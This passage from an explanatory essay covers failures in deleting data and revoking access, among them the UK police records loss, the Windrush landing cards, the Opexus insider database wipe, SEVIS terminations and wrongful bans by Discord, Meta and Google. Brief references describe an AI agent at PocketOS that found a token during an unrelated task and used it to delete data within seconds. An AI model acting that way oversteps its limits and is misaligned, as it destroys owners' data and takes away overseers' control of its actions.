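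The 112,697 people affected had 209,550 offence records between them, according to the BBC's *Deleted police records were on outdated 1970s IT system*. The error also deleted 26,329 DNA records and 195 full sets of fingerprints from two connected databases. Police Professional's *Home Secretary launches investigation into 400,000 missing police records* (2021) used a higher early public figure in its headline. In May, Malthouse told Parliament that the program had deleted no conviction records, and only records of cases from before 2015.

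The review commissioned by the UK government focuses more on the lack of checks than on the coding error. Staff followed code review procedures loosely or not at all, and never tested some parts of the change. The review team could not find the supporting documents. The programmers had worked together for so long that colleagues tended to accept their work without examining it.

The timetable gave the team a chance to catch the mistake, but a waiting period only helps if someone uses it to check. The code went onto the system in February 2020 but first ran in November, when it scheduled records for deletion the following January. For several weeks the wrong records were on the list and still in the database. Police Professional reported claims that the error had taken 48 days to identify, which fits the November run. Anyone who had compared a sample of the list with the legal rules during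 that time could have stopped the deletion before any records were lost.

After the deletion, users sent in queries over a 48-hour period, and the department wrongly gave the all-clear in response to the first alert. The team did not fully understand what had happened until Monday 11 January. All the data still existed in some form, so in the terms of the dental example, the recovery point was excellent but the recovery time was not.

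*Kit Malthouse* (2021), a statement by the policing minister that February, sets out a four-phase plan. Engineers first wrote code to extract a complete list of what the program had deleted. They then worked out which systems and police forces each loss affected. Only after that could they start restoring records. The fourth phase was to delete the data that the faulty program should have removed but didn't.

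The police forces received their lists on 7 February, four weeks after the deletion. The Home Office's approval process caused five days of that delay, which were avoidable according to the review. The engineers restored more than 99% of the data on the main system within the planned 15 weeks. Staff had to enter the rest by hand, and Malthouse announced the end of the work on 24 May, just over 19 weeks after the deletion. Returning the whole database to its state on 8 January would have been faster, but it would have erased everything that police forces had entered since.

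In the meantime, officers could search other systems, in particular the separate Police National Database, and the Home Office made the deleted DNA profiles available by another route. In January Malthouse could not rule out that the loss would compromise a criminal case. By May he knew of no police operation that it had significantly harmed, although police chiefs were still investigating. This is reassuring, but some effects may have gone unnoticed, because an officer who searches for a suspect and finds nothing cannot tell that a match is missing.

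The review also recommended that the system automatically suspend any process that exceeds a set limit, such as a maximum number of deletions. Such a limit could have stopped the program after the first few thousand records, leaving much less to restore, though it would not have corrected the code.

### The Windrush landing cards

The "Windrush generation" are people who came to Britain from Commonwealth countries, particularly in the Caribbean, between 1948 and 1973. The Home Office destroyed some of their landing cards in 2010, and many of them later had trouble proving that they were in the country legally. Human officials decided to destroy the cards, so the case isn't evidence about automated deletion, but it does show how people are affected when they can't prove their legal status.

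An immigration law that came into force in 1973 gave Commonwealth citizens already settled in Britain the right to stay indefinitely. The National Audit Office's *Handling of the Windrush situation* (2018) found that the Home Office had kept no record of who held this right and had given them no papers to confirm it. This made little difference for decades, until laws passed in 2014 and 2016 extended checks on immigration status by landlords, employers, banks and public bodies. People who had lived in Britain for most of their lives now had to produce documents the government had never issued.

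The Windrush landing cards recorded when people arrived in the UK. Casalicchio (2018), in *Fury over revelation that Home Office destroyed thousands of Windrush landing cards*, reports a former Home Office employee's claim that the department disposed of the cards when it closed a Croydon office in October 2010. The employee also said staff had warned managers that older Caribbean-born residents might need them. Officials at the UK Border Agency, then part of the Home Office, had decided in 2009 to dispose of the cards, according to PoliticsHome's *Decision to destroy Windrush landing documents taken under Labour insists Theresa May*.

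The cards may not have helped much. The Home Office argued that a card proved when someone had entered Britain but not that they had gone on living there. That is correct, and it mattered legally because people could lose their right to stay by spending two years abroad. But applicants also had to prove their date of entry, and for some this was the hardest fact to establish because they had arrived as children on a parent's passport. The Home Office later told Parliament that the great majority of citizens of independent Commonwealth countries had not needed landing cards before the 1973 change, and that officers had filled in only a very small number for them. If so, most of the people affected never had a card.

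The destruction of the cards also cannot explain cases that came before it. *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020), an independent inquiry, describes a man called Nathaniel, who had arrived in Britain in the 1950s and went on holiday to Jamaica in 2001. The cards were still in storage when immigration authorities refused to let him return because they no longer accepted the passport he had held for some 45 years. He died in Jamaica nine years later, unable to afford treatment for prostate cancer.

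After 2010, Home Office staff sometimes asked other applicants for evidence of every year they had lived in Britain, often more than 40 years, and in some cases for more than one document per year. Anthony Bryan had lived there for 53 years when officials detained him and booked him on a flight to Jamaica. PoliticsHome's *Home Office 'unlawfully' locked up Windrush victims, say MPs* reports that a parliamentary committee later concluded the Home Office had no right to detain him or another long-term resident, Paulette Wilson.

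Nobody knows how many people were harmed. The Home Office reviewed 11,800 cases of Caribbean nationals it had detained or removed from the country since 2002. In 164 cases it found signs in the files that the person might have arrived before 1973, and it judged that it had most likely acted wrongfully towards 18 people. The National Audit Office criticised the department for looking only at Caribbean nationals. The review also left out people who had lost a job, a home or a driving licence without being detained.

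The harm from a missing record depends on what other evidence officials accept. An internal Home Office instruction from 2006 told staff that they could treat applicants as settled without conclusive documents if other evidence was reasonably persuasive, such as having married and raised a family in Britain before 1973. Staff did not always follow it. After the scandal broke in 2018, a special Home Office team helped people establish their status, and by the end of that September it had given papers to 2,658 of them. The old records were still missing, but the department had become more willing to help people prove their case in other ways.

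Some people waited many years for new papers. Williams describes a Jamaican woman who had entered Britain in the 1960s and had several children there. In 2008, aged 72, she asked the Home Office to confirm her right to stay. A thief had taken the passport that contained her proof, so she sent a letter from her doctor. Officials did not dispute that she had arrived before 1973, but they refused her application for lack of proof, and she left the country. The Home Office confirmed her right to stay many years later.

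## Revoking access too late

*Late revocation* occurs when an organisation withdraws access after it should have ended. A delay of a few minutes can allow serious harm, whereas the Home Office could have kept the Windrush landing cards for another year at little cost.

### How a revocation spreads

A revocation may begin when an employer dismisses someone, a company learns that a thief has copied one of its keys, or a customer withdraws a budgeting app's permission to read their bank account. A person or program then has to remove the access in every system that grants it.

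When a company dismisses an employee, it usually starts by disabling their main account in its central directory, which checks passwords for many services. This prevents new logins, but the employee may still have access to services they are already logged in to, because most services check a password only once, when the user logs in. After that they rely on a *session*, a stored record that the browser has already logged in, or a *token*, a string of data that a program sends with each request.

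Many tokens contain the holder's name, an expiry time and the directory's digital signature. A service that receives one checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the directory. This is fast and works even if the directory is briefly down, but the service keeps accepting the token until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the account. A service can instead query the directory on every request, but then it stops working whenever the directory is down.

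Some credentials don't depend on the main account. A shared password works until someone changes it, and that person then has to give the new one to everyone else who needs it. An engineer may have created a key that belongs to a project rather than to the engineer. A certificate, a signed file that proves the identity of a person or machine, may not expire for months. Its issuer can add it to a list of revoked certificates, but some software never checks the list, and some uses an old copy.

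A stolen key poses a different problem because cancelling it immediately also stops any of the owner's programs that depend on it. The owner can avoid this by creating a new key, installing it in every program that uses the old one, and only then cancelling the old one, but the thief can keep using the stolen key in the meantime. An owner who doesn't know which programs use the key has a strong reason to put off replacing it.

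When a customer withdraws consent, cancelling a budgeting app's token stops the app from reading new transactions. The company that runs the app still has copies of the old ones, and the customer usually can't check whether it deletes them.

### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time from when access should end to when the last credential stops working. If access should end at time $t_0$, and credential $i$ stops working at time $t_i$, the window is

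$$W = \max_i(t_i) - t_0$$

The formula takes the maximum because one working credential is enough to get in. An administrator who revokes nine credentials within a minute but forgets the tenth has not shortened the window.

Suppose a company dismisses a technician at 14:00, and the personnel office phones the IT department. At 14:25, the technician's laptop automatically fetches a new token that lasts an hour. An administrator disables the technician's main account at 14:30, but the token still works until 15:25, 85 minutes after the dismissal.

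The technician has a second account, which a colleague set up two years ago to test a reporting tool. It has its own password and doesn't include the technician's name, so nobody thinks of it. An auditor finds and disables it six weeks later.

| Setup | Main account's last token expires | Second account stops working | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, second account forgotten | 15:25 | Six weeks later | Six weeks |
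| Five-minute tokens, second account forgotten | 14:35 at the latest | Six weeks later | Six weeks |
| One-hour tokens, both accounts disabled at 14:30 | 15:25 | 14:30 | 85 minutes |
| Five-minute tokens, both accounts disabled at 14:30 | 14:35 at the latest | 14:30 | 35 minutes at most |

The table assumes that the technician has no open session on the second account. Shorter token lifetimes do not shorten the window until someone finds that account. Once someone finds it, the half hour between the dismissal and the administrator's action becomes the largest part of the delay.

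The company could disable the account before giving the technician the news. If it did so at 13:59, a one-hour token might still work until 14:59. To ensure that any token had expired by 14:00, it would have to disable the account by 13:00, and the technician would probably notice when the laptop failed to fetch a new one. Alternatively, the company could use services that can end a session on command.

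The harm from revoking access late depends on what the credential allows as well as how long it keeps working. A former employee who can only read the canteen menu can do little harm in six weeks, but one with administrative rights can create a new account within a minute. That person may then still have access after the company has disabled every account on its list.

Revoking a person's access does not retrieve a customer list they have already copied, and the company may never find all the copies. A person with permission to change data may also have deleted records and their backups, and erased the logs that would show the company what to repair. Re-enabling a wrongly disabled account is simpler, although it does not make up for the time without access.

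### Opexus and the account left open

Opexus, a company in Washington, supplies software that US federal agencies use for audits, investigations and public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. It served more than 45 agencies and hosted some of their data on its own servers. In 2023 and 2024 it hired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, as engineers. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation and had gone to prison. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company's background checks went back seven years, not far enough to reach those convictions.

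The convictions came to light when Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures US bank deposits. Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that FDIC officials ran their own check and warned Opexus's chief information security officer that the brothers were an insider threat. Opexus therefore knew of the risk before it dismissed them, and it could choose when to do so.

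It did so on 18 February 2025, in an online meeting. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a detailed timeline, with the company listed as "Company-1". The times are approximate, and an indictment contains accusations rather than findings.

| Time | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| 16:50 | Opexus has dismissed the brothers. It disables Sohaib's Windows account and his VPN, the encrypted connection to its network |
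| 16:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected |
| 16:56 | Muneeb blocks other users from an agency's database and then deletes it |
| 16:58 | He deletes a production database of the Department of Homeland Security |
| 16:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases |
| 17:52 | He has deleted about 96 databases |
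| 18:22 to 18:28 | He copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

On this timeline, Opexus ended Sohaib's access almost exactly when it should have. Muneeb's exposure window lasted at least 62 minutes. Cutting off Sohaib achieved little because he could still talk to Muneeb while Muneeb worked.

Muneeb would have deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. At that pace, he would have deleted about seven even if Opexus had noticed and cut him off by 17:00. If a human reviewer had taken 15 minutes to decide whether to disable the account, Muneeb would have deleted more than 20 in that time.

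Disabling Muneeb's network account an hour earlier might not have prevented the copying at 18:22, because the files were already on the laptop. Opexus would have had to lock the laptop remotely or collect it before the meeting. Prosecutors allege that a co-conspirator reinstalled the operating system on both brothers' laptops three days later, which would have removed traces of what they had done.

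Accounts differ on the number of databases. Bloomberg News reported that Mandiant, a security firm that investigated for the law firm advising Opexus's owner, counted more than 30. Prosecutors later gave a figure of about 96.

Accounts also differ on how long the deletions took. HUD OIG, the inspector general's office of the US housing department, said when it announced the verdict against Sohaib that they took place "over the course of several hours". According to the indictment, they took 56 minutes. The indictment is more specific, and the longer period may include the copying that evening, but the announcement draws on evidence presented at trial and can't simply be dismissed.

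Opexus admitted to CyberScoop that it had handled the dismissals badly and had failed to cut off the brothers' access immediately. It said it had since retrained its human resources staff to follow its standard procedures. This suggests that it had a suitable procedure but someone skipped a step for one of the two brothers, who were dismissed in the same meeting.

Disabling Muneeb's own account might not have been enough to keep him out if one of Sohaib's claims was correct. After the meeting, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees, claiming among other things that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password for the databases. Bloomberg News reported in June 2025 that the FBI was looking into his claims.

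### What the agencies lost

Opexus's internal investigation found that the deletions had taken two of its main systems offline and permanently destroyed some data. The company told CyberScoop it had helped customers restore their data, so copies of at least some databases survived.

Several agencies told Bloomberg News that they had lost any Freedom of Information requests filed in a four-day period starting on 14 February. The deletions came just after that period, so the last usable backup may have dated from 14 February, although the agencies blamed only a "data failure" at Opexus. At the Export-Import Bank, the disruption affected all requests filed between 18 February and 18 March. People who filed requests in those periods may have waited for answers to requests that had been lost.

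Establishing what the brothers had taken was harder. Opexus told customers it had no evidence that anyone had removed sensitive information, but Mandiant found the 1,805 files copied to the USB drive. Almost four months after the dismissals, inspectors general at more than a dozen agencies were still trying to work out which data the brothers could have seen, copied or deleted. An agency in that position has to treat all the data the account could reach as exposed.

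### Where the prosecutions stand

Both brothers denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg News interviewed them in 2025. Federal agents arrested them on 3 December that year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*.

On 15 April 2026 Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The indictment's two computer fraud counts against him are for damaging the computer that held a Homeland Security database and for taking information from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of discrimination at work. The charge that he stole tax data on at least 450 people is not among the pleas listed, so it remains an allegation.

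Sohaib had signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts the same day. Partway through the hearing, the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, and he answered no. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia still allowed prosecutors to use the signed statement at his trial, because he had agreed to that in the plea agreement.

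On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password, and possessing a firearm despite his criminal record. HUD OIG's announcement does not give an outcome for a fourth charge, witness tampering. The conspiracy verdict establishes that he joined an unlawful plan, but it does not establish that every time and number in the indictment is correct.

Faster revocation on 18 February 2025 could not have prevented the events behind the password charge, because they happened before the two men were dismissed. According to the trial evidence, Muneeb asked Sohaib on 1 February for the password of someone who had complained to the EEOC. Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database, and somebody then used it to get into the complainant's email.

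The court had planned to sentence Sohaib on 9 September 2026. By 10 July, the Justice Department's page on the case listed the next court date as a sentencing hearing on 16 December, so the court had probably postponed Sohaib's sentencing, though the page did not name the brother concerned. TechSpot reported after the trial that Muneeb had begun writing to the court from prison to try to withdraw his plea.

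### Passwords that still worked in December

Opexus could disable its employees' accounts, but it had no control over the passwords that members of the public used elsewhere. Prosecutors allege that Muneeb transferred about 5,400 email addresses and passwords from the company's network. The scheme relied on people using the same password for the EEOC's complaints website and other accounts. He allegedly wrote programs to try the passwords on a hotel chain's website and logged in to victims' email accounts hundreds of times.

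The two wire fraud counts in the indictment date from 1 December 2025, more than nine months after the dismissal. In one, Muneeb booked a flight with a victim's airline miles. In the other, he tried to log in to another victim's account, which triggered a two-factor code, a one-time code the service asks for in addition to the password.

This case illustrates why a leaked password can stay usable for so long. Opexus or the commission could have forced people to choose new passwords for the complaints website, but only the account holders or the other companies could stop the old passwords from working on the airline and bank accounts, and they first had to learn of the theft. The case can't establish how long stolen passwords usually stay valid or how soon thieves first use them, because it involves one defendant and the indictment gives no date for the copying of most of the passwords.

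Prosecutors also allege that Muneeb changed the email address on some victims' accounts to one he controlled. If a company sent a password reset to the address on file, it would then go to him. Revoking access too late can therefore lock the rightful owner out of the account.

### Credentials that expire and accounts that close themselves

A short-lived credential stops working after minutes or hours unless the issuer renews it, so the issuer can revoke access by refusing the next renewal. Expiry also disables copies that nobody knows about, such as a token left in an old file. The token that the PocketOS agent found during an unrelated task would have been useless if it had expired an hour after PocketOS created it.

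Short token lifetimes make access less reliable because every program has to reach the issuer regularly. If the issuer is down for longer than a token lasts, all the programs lose access. Each program also needs a longer-lasting proof of identity to renew its token, and a thief who copies that proof can keep renewing until someone cancels it.

Even a token that expires after an hour can last too long. All the deletions on the prosecutors' timeline would have fit within that hour, and the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds. Short-lived credentials are better at limiting access that someone forgot to revoke than at stopping someone who acts immediately.

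To reduce delays in revoking access after a dismissal, software can disable every account linked to the person and end their open sessions when the personnel office enters a leaving time. If Opexus had used such a system and entered both names, nobody would have had to remember Muneeb's account separately. However, the software can only disable accounts that someone has linked to the right person, so the technician's old test account would stay active unless the company kept a complete list of accounts and their owners.

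Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) notes that US employers often deactivate credentials before telling staff they have been dismissed, and calls the practice neither generous nor humane. Some people learn that they have lost their job when they can't log in. An employer can avoid this by revoking access at the start of the dismissal meeting, provided that its systems end open sessions immediately.

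Software can also revoke access based on what an account is doing. The review of the deleted British police records recommended suspending any process that exceeded a set limit. A similar limit for user accounts might suspend anyone who deletes more than three databases in ten minutes. At the average pace in the indictment, Muneeb would have reached that limit in about two minutes. The limit would not stop an agent that deletes its only target with its first command.

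The case for letting software suspend an account without waiting for a human is strongest when the account can destroy or copy valuable data and an administrator can easily restore access. A human can then review the suspension while the account is off. The account holder loses some working time if the alarm was false, but if it was correct, waiting for a review could have lost the company data that it cannot get back.

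But the trigger for revoking access may be wrong. A personnel clerk may enter the wrong leaving date, or an engineer may be deleting dozens of old databases at a manager's request. Suspending an engineer during an emergency repair could prolong an outage for every customer, and cancelling a key that several programs share stops all of them. Immediate revocation is therefore safest when the software can suspend one person's access without stopping anything else, and when someone authorized to restore it is on duty.

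## Revoking access wrongly

A *wrongful revocation* withdraws access from someone entitled to keep it. By the time an administrator restores access, the person may have missed a payment, a dose of medicine or a legal deadline. Some platforms may also delete an account's contents if the owner loses an appeal or never makes one.

### What happens before access returns

Suppose a benefits agency's program confuses two people with the same name and stops the wrong person's monthly payment of £900. The payment is due on the 1st, and the claimant's rent on the 5th. An official finds the mistake and pays the money in full on the 19th. By then the claimant has paid the landlord a £30 late fee and taken out a loan for the rent that costs £45 in interest. The agency's records show that the claimant has received every payment, but the claimant is £75 worse off.

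The agency could pay another £75 if its rules allow this and the claimant has kept the receipts. But money is a poor remedy if the claimant also went two weeks without an inhaler and ended up in hospital.

The harm jumps when a deadline passes, rather than growing evenly with time. If the official had paid on the 4th, the claimant would have paid the rent on time and lost nothing, but a payment on the 6th would have been too late to avoid the fee. The agency usually doesn't know when a claimant's bills are due, so it has to ask to find out which mistakes are urgent.

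The reason given for a revocation can also do harm. If a school hears that a platform has banned a teacher over child abuse images, the school will not learn that the platform was wrong just because the platform restores the account.

### The foreign students' records

In spring 2025 the US government ended thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, the database it uses to track them, then restored the records within weeks. Two permissions were at stake: a student visa, which allows its holder to enter the country, and student status, which allows the holder to stay, study and in some cases work.

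The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* describes the process based on testimony by Andre Watson, then a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security. In mid-March the department compared about 1.3 million student visa records with a national police database. It got about 16,000 matches and discarded about 60% as false, leaving 6,400.

Even a correct match proved little, because the police database includes crime victims, missing persons and people whose charges prosecutors dropped. Watson testified that his department had reviewed the matches case by case. According to AIP, it is unclear whether this review spared anyone. The State Department revoked about 3,000 visas.

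The number of SEVIS terminations was higher. According to *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a March 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a government witness estimated that officials had started about 5,500 between January and early May 2025, compared with about six in all of 2024. The decisions were partly automated, since software made the comparison and officials ended the records. Removing the false matches corrected mistaken identities but did not help students whose database entries were accurate but irrelevant.

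Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, an Indian computer science graduate in Texas, was one of these students. Police had arrested her for shoplifting in 2023, and the case was dismissed after she took a course and did community service. The government's spreadsheet listed the outcome as "DISMISSED".

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Officials end her SEVIS record without warning; the State Department revokes her visa shortly afterwards |
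| 5 April | Her university tells her |
| 11 April | She sues |
| 21 April | The court orders the government to restore the record |
| 25 April | The government announces in court that it will restore students' terminated records |
| 13 May | A letter confirms that her record is active again, backdated to 4 April |
| 18 March 2026 | The court rules that the termination was unlawful |

Students had filed nearly a hundred federal lawsuits by the time of the April announcement (Michigan Public, 2025). In another case, *Doe v. Noem* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that the terminations would keep causing irreparable harm unless the court intervened. On 22 May, a court in California issued a nationwide order barring the government from reversing the restoration, according to AIP.

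Backdating the record closed the gap in Bushireddy's status on paper, but for the 16 days between her university's notice and the court's order, she had good reason to think she had to leave. On its website, the Department of Homeland Security told students in her position to apply for reinstatement or leave the United States immediately, and warned that they had lost permission to work. The government later argued that ending a SEVIS record did not end a student's status. The judge found this implausible because the website still carried the same advice.

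Some of the damage remained after the correction. The State Department did not restore the visas, so a student who goes home to see a sick relative must apply for a new visa to return and may not get it. Students who had followed the government's advice and left were even worse off. NAFSA, an association for international education, called for guidance to help them get new visas without the episode counting against them.

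Bushireddy's record also still shows the termination, because nobody can delete a record's history from SEVIS. A permanent history is normally a safeguard because it lets an investigator see who changed what. But any official who opens her file will also see that the government once ended her status. Attaching the court's ruling to the entry would reduce the risk of this counting against her and preserve the evidence of the mistake.

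The government asked the judge to dismiss the case because it had already restored the record. She refused, partly because the government had not "completely and irrevocably eradicated the effects" of the termination. This legal test is close to the definition of exact restoration. Other courts were less strict and dismissed some students' cases once their records were active again.

The judge in the Bushireddy ruling also noted that only students who could afford to sue had their stories documented in court, so little is known about the others.

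### Discord's mistaken bans

In 2026, a bug made Discord ban users instead of pausing their uploads for a staff review. It also stopped the bans from ending automatically. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the bans stayed in place even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts".

LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) reports that the bug bypassed human review. The bans did come before the review, but Discord's statement indicates that staff still reviewed them. Staff reached the right decision, but the software did not apply it. A daily list of accounts that were still banned after staff had cleared them would have exposed the bug within a day or so.

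The company's figures differ slightly. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, counted about 8,000 accounts banned since May and about 200 more over one weekend in early July. The support team gave 8,200 and a further 200. According to Vishnevskiy, pictures of grids, such as chessboards and game inventories, led to only the 200 weekend bans, though headlines blamed them for the bans in general. The images behind the other bans were also harmless, but he did not describe them.

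PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) suggests how a chessboard could resemble illegal material. Many platforms use *perceptual hashing*, which reduces a picture to a short code that stays much the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. The program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours.

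In a simplified version, a row of squares with brightness 200, 40, 210 and 30 becomes "darker, lighter, darker" from left to right. A row with brightness 120, 100, 130 and 90 gets the same code, although the two pictures may look quite different. Any regular pattern of light and dark squares could therefore match another. Discord has confirmed that it matches images by similarity but not that it uses this method, so this is only a plausible explanation.

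The bans affected about one in 24,000 of the platform's more than 200 million monthly users. The matching system's error rate can't be calculated from Discord's statement, which omits both the number of images the system flagged and how many of those were harmless.

Discord says it has unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central reports that users of X disputed this in a community note, a correction that users add to a post, and LevelUp found Discord users who said they were still locked out. Some of those Discord users may have lost their accounts for other reasons.

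The bug took two months to find, but Discord could still reverse the bans because it had not erased the accounts. Discord keeps its database backups for 30 to 45 days. If it had erased an account on 15 May, the last backup containing it would have expired by 29 June, about a week before the company announced the mistake.

### Complaints about Meta

Users of Meta's Facebook and Instagram say they could not get anyone to reconsider their bans. In CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*, Monica Montone, a Pennsylvania gym owner, says Meta suspended her pages over child sexual exploitation, an accusation she calls completely untrue. George Dixon, an IT analyst banned for the same reason, wondered whether the police would come to his door. Eric Cunningham, a teacher, says Meta rejected his appeal within minutes.

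Others describe losing their personal history. Jasmine Ault told Canada's CBC that Meta had disabled accounts holding 20 years of her data and closed her appeal within minutes, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*. She says she could reach only a chatbot, even after paying for faster service. In March, WABI's *Facebook account disabled?* (2026) reported that a woman had been locked out after 17 years and that Meta was introducing a support hub for people who lose access to their accounts.

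Businesses lose income as well. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta accused her of fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her it would permanently delete all her information and she could not ask for another review.

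These reports come from the users themselves, and a person who had broken the rules might tell a similar story. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, but the number of signatures does not show how many bans were wrong. An appeal's rejection within minutes suggests, but does not prove, that the review was automated. According to Constantin, though, Meta announced in March that AI would do more of the judging of accounts and handling of appeals, and it later laid off some of the people who had done that work.

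Meta says that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If the figures are right, going back to human moderators for every decision would produce more wrongful bans. But the figures are relative, and Meta has not said how many mistakes human staff make. If staff made 1,000 mistakes in a given set of cases, the new tools would still make 870. The figures also don't distinguish between wrongly removed posts and wrongly deleted accounts.

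A lower error rate also makes little difference to someone whose appeal goes to the system that made the mistake. Suppose Meta wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. If a separate reviewer recognises 90% of the mistakes, 100 people stay banned. If the program that banned them reviews the same posts and gives the same answers, all 1,000 stay banned.

### What the Oversight Board decided

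On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time. Its decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The board agreed with Meta that the posts were credible threats and that a permanent ban was right.

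The board also criticised Meta for acting too slowly. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew, which most people could not have done. The delay left her in danger, and the board thought it had also given the account holder fewer chances to change his behaviour. Platforms evidently also act too quickly against harmless accounts, so making every decision faster would fix only the delays.

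More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board comments that met its terms, most of them about their own bans. Many said that Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material, that they could not appeal, or that they could not download their content. Some said strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules. The board called these experiences anecdotal, and it has no power to hear such complaints as appeals.

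The board considers an appeal ineffective if the same automated process examines the same inputs again. It says users should be able to give written reasons, and human review should take priority in borderline cases. Written reasons would help most when an account has been hijacked, because it may not be clear from the posts alone that someone else made them.

The board also found a large gap between Meta's penalties on Instagram. Before banning this user, Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway. The board suggested a read-only period, in which a user can view the account but not post, and, for some serious cases, a long suspension with a fixed end. Either would stop harmful posts while leaving the account intact.

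Because the case was a pilot, the board set out principles rather than formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the decision but promised only to respond after a review, according to AndroGuider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026).

### Google's mistaken lockout

Noah Dunnagan, a software developer at Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, reported on 28 November that Google had banned his account. The ban cut him off from Gmail, Google Photos and Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. According to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, Google's message said that a computer program or bot might have created the account.

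Google restored the account after senior staff noticed the case, and said an automated scanning system had banned it by mistake. It said the ban was unrelated to the account holder's use of AI. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised improvements, including much wider use of codes sent by text message to speed up appeals.

A text message is a sensible check for this mistake because it lets the owner quickly show that a person controls the account. It would not help someone accused of posting illegal images, since reading a text message proves nothing about the images. It would also fail for an owner who had changed phone numbers.

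Google also said that people who break the rules of its AI tools will lose access to those tools before it closes their whole account. This limits the harm of a false alarm, because a developer wrongly locked out of a coding tool can still read email, including any about the appeal.

Other users wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that Google's appeals were largely automated and that they had lost decades of data. TechRadar did not verify these claims. Neither Google's admission nor Dunnagan's case gives an error rate. His case shows that a public complaint can get a mistake corrected, but someone with few followers can't rely on that.

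### When the time to appeal runs out

A suspension can become permanent if the user misses the appeal deadline. On Facebook, users usually have 180 days to appeal, though this varies by region, according to Fox News' *Meta launches community notes for Facebook to replace fact-checking*. If a user misses the deadline or loses the appeal, Facebook permanently disables the account and accepts no further requests for review.

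Suppose Facebook wrongly suspends an account on 1 March 2026 and takes a week to reject any appeal, as Meta did with Hanson's.

| What the owner does | When the loss becomes final |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the owner is ill and doesn't see the notice | 28 August, after 180 days |
| Appeals on 2 March | 9 March |
| Spends months collecting evidence and appeals on 27 August | 3 September |

An owner who appeals at once can lose the account almost six months sooner than one who does nothing. A quick appeal makes sense if the mistake is obvious and a human will review the appeal. If a program is likely to reject it, the owner may do better to collect evidence first, but has to go without the account in the meantime, which is hardly practical for a business that depends on it.

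The right to a review ends on these dates, and Facebook may erase the contents later. Press reports often call an account "deleted" when its owner just can't reach it. Constantin describes how hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. If Meta could then restore the accounts, it had not yet erased them.

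Google's rules link disabling an account to deleting it more openly. *Your account is disabled* says that if an appeal fails and the owner takes no further action, Google will disable the account permanently and consider it for deletion. That wording gives the owner no deadline for acting. For some violations, Google reviews up to two appeals, and a Google reviewer looks at the second along with any new information.

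The owner can sometimes save a copy of the data. When Google disables an account because the user appears to be too young, the user can sign in and download data during the first 14 days, according to Google's *Update your account to meet age requirements*. After that, the user may still be able to download data from some services. A copy preserves old photos but doesn't restore the email address, so the owner may still be unable to reset the passwords of other accounts that use it.

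### Does the case for fast suspension justify deletion?

Platforms have good reasons to suspend some accounts before hearing from their owners. If a user is sharing images of child abuse, more people may see and copy them every hour the account stays open. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, considers perceptual hashing one of the two most effective ways to find such material, according to PetaPixel. A thief who has taken over an account can defraud the owner's friends while a reviewer is still examining the case. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

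Mistakes also harm child safety. Investigators testified in a civil trial against Meta that AI systems were overwhelming law enforcement with false reports, according to CBS News. Reviewing a false report, such as one about a photo of a gym, takes police time away from real victims.

The benefits of acting fast all come from suspending the account and hiding its posts, which stops anyone from using it to share images or deceive the owner's friends. Deleting the account's contents a week later adds no protection. If one file is illegal, the platform can hide that file and keep the owner's other photos.

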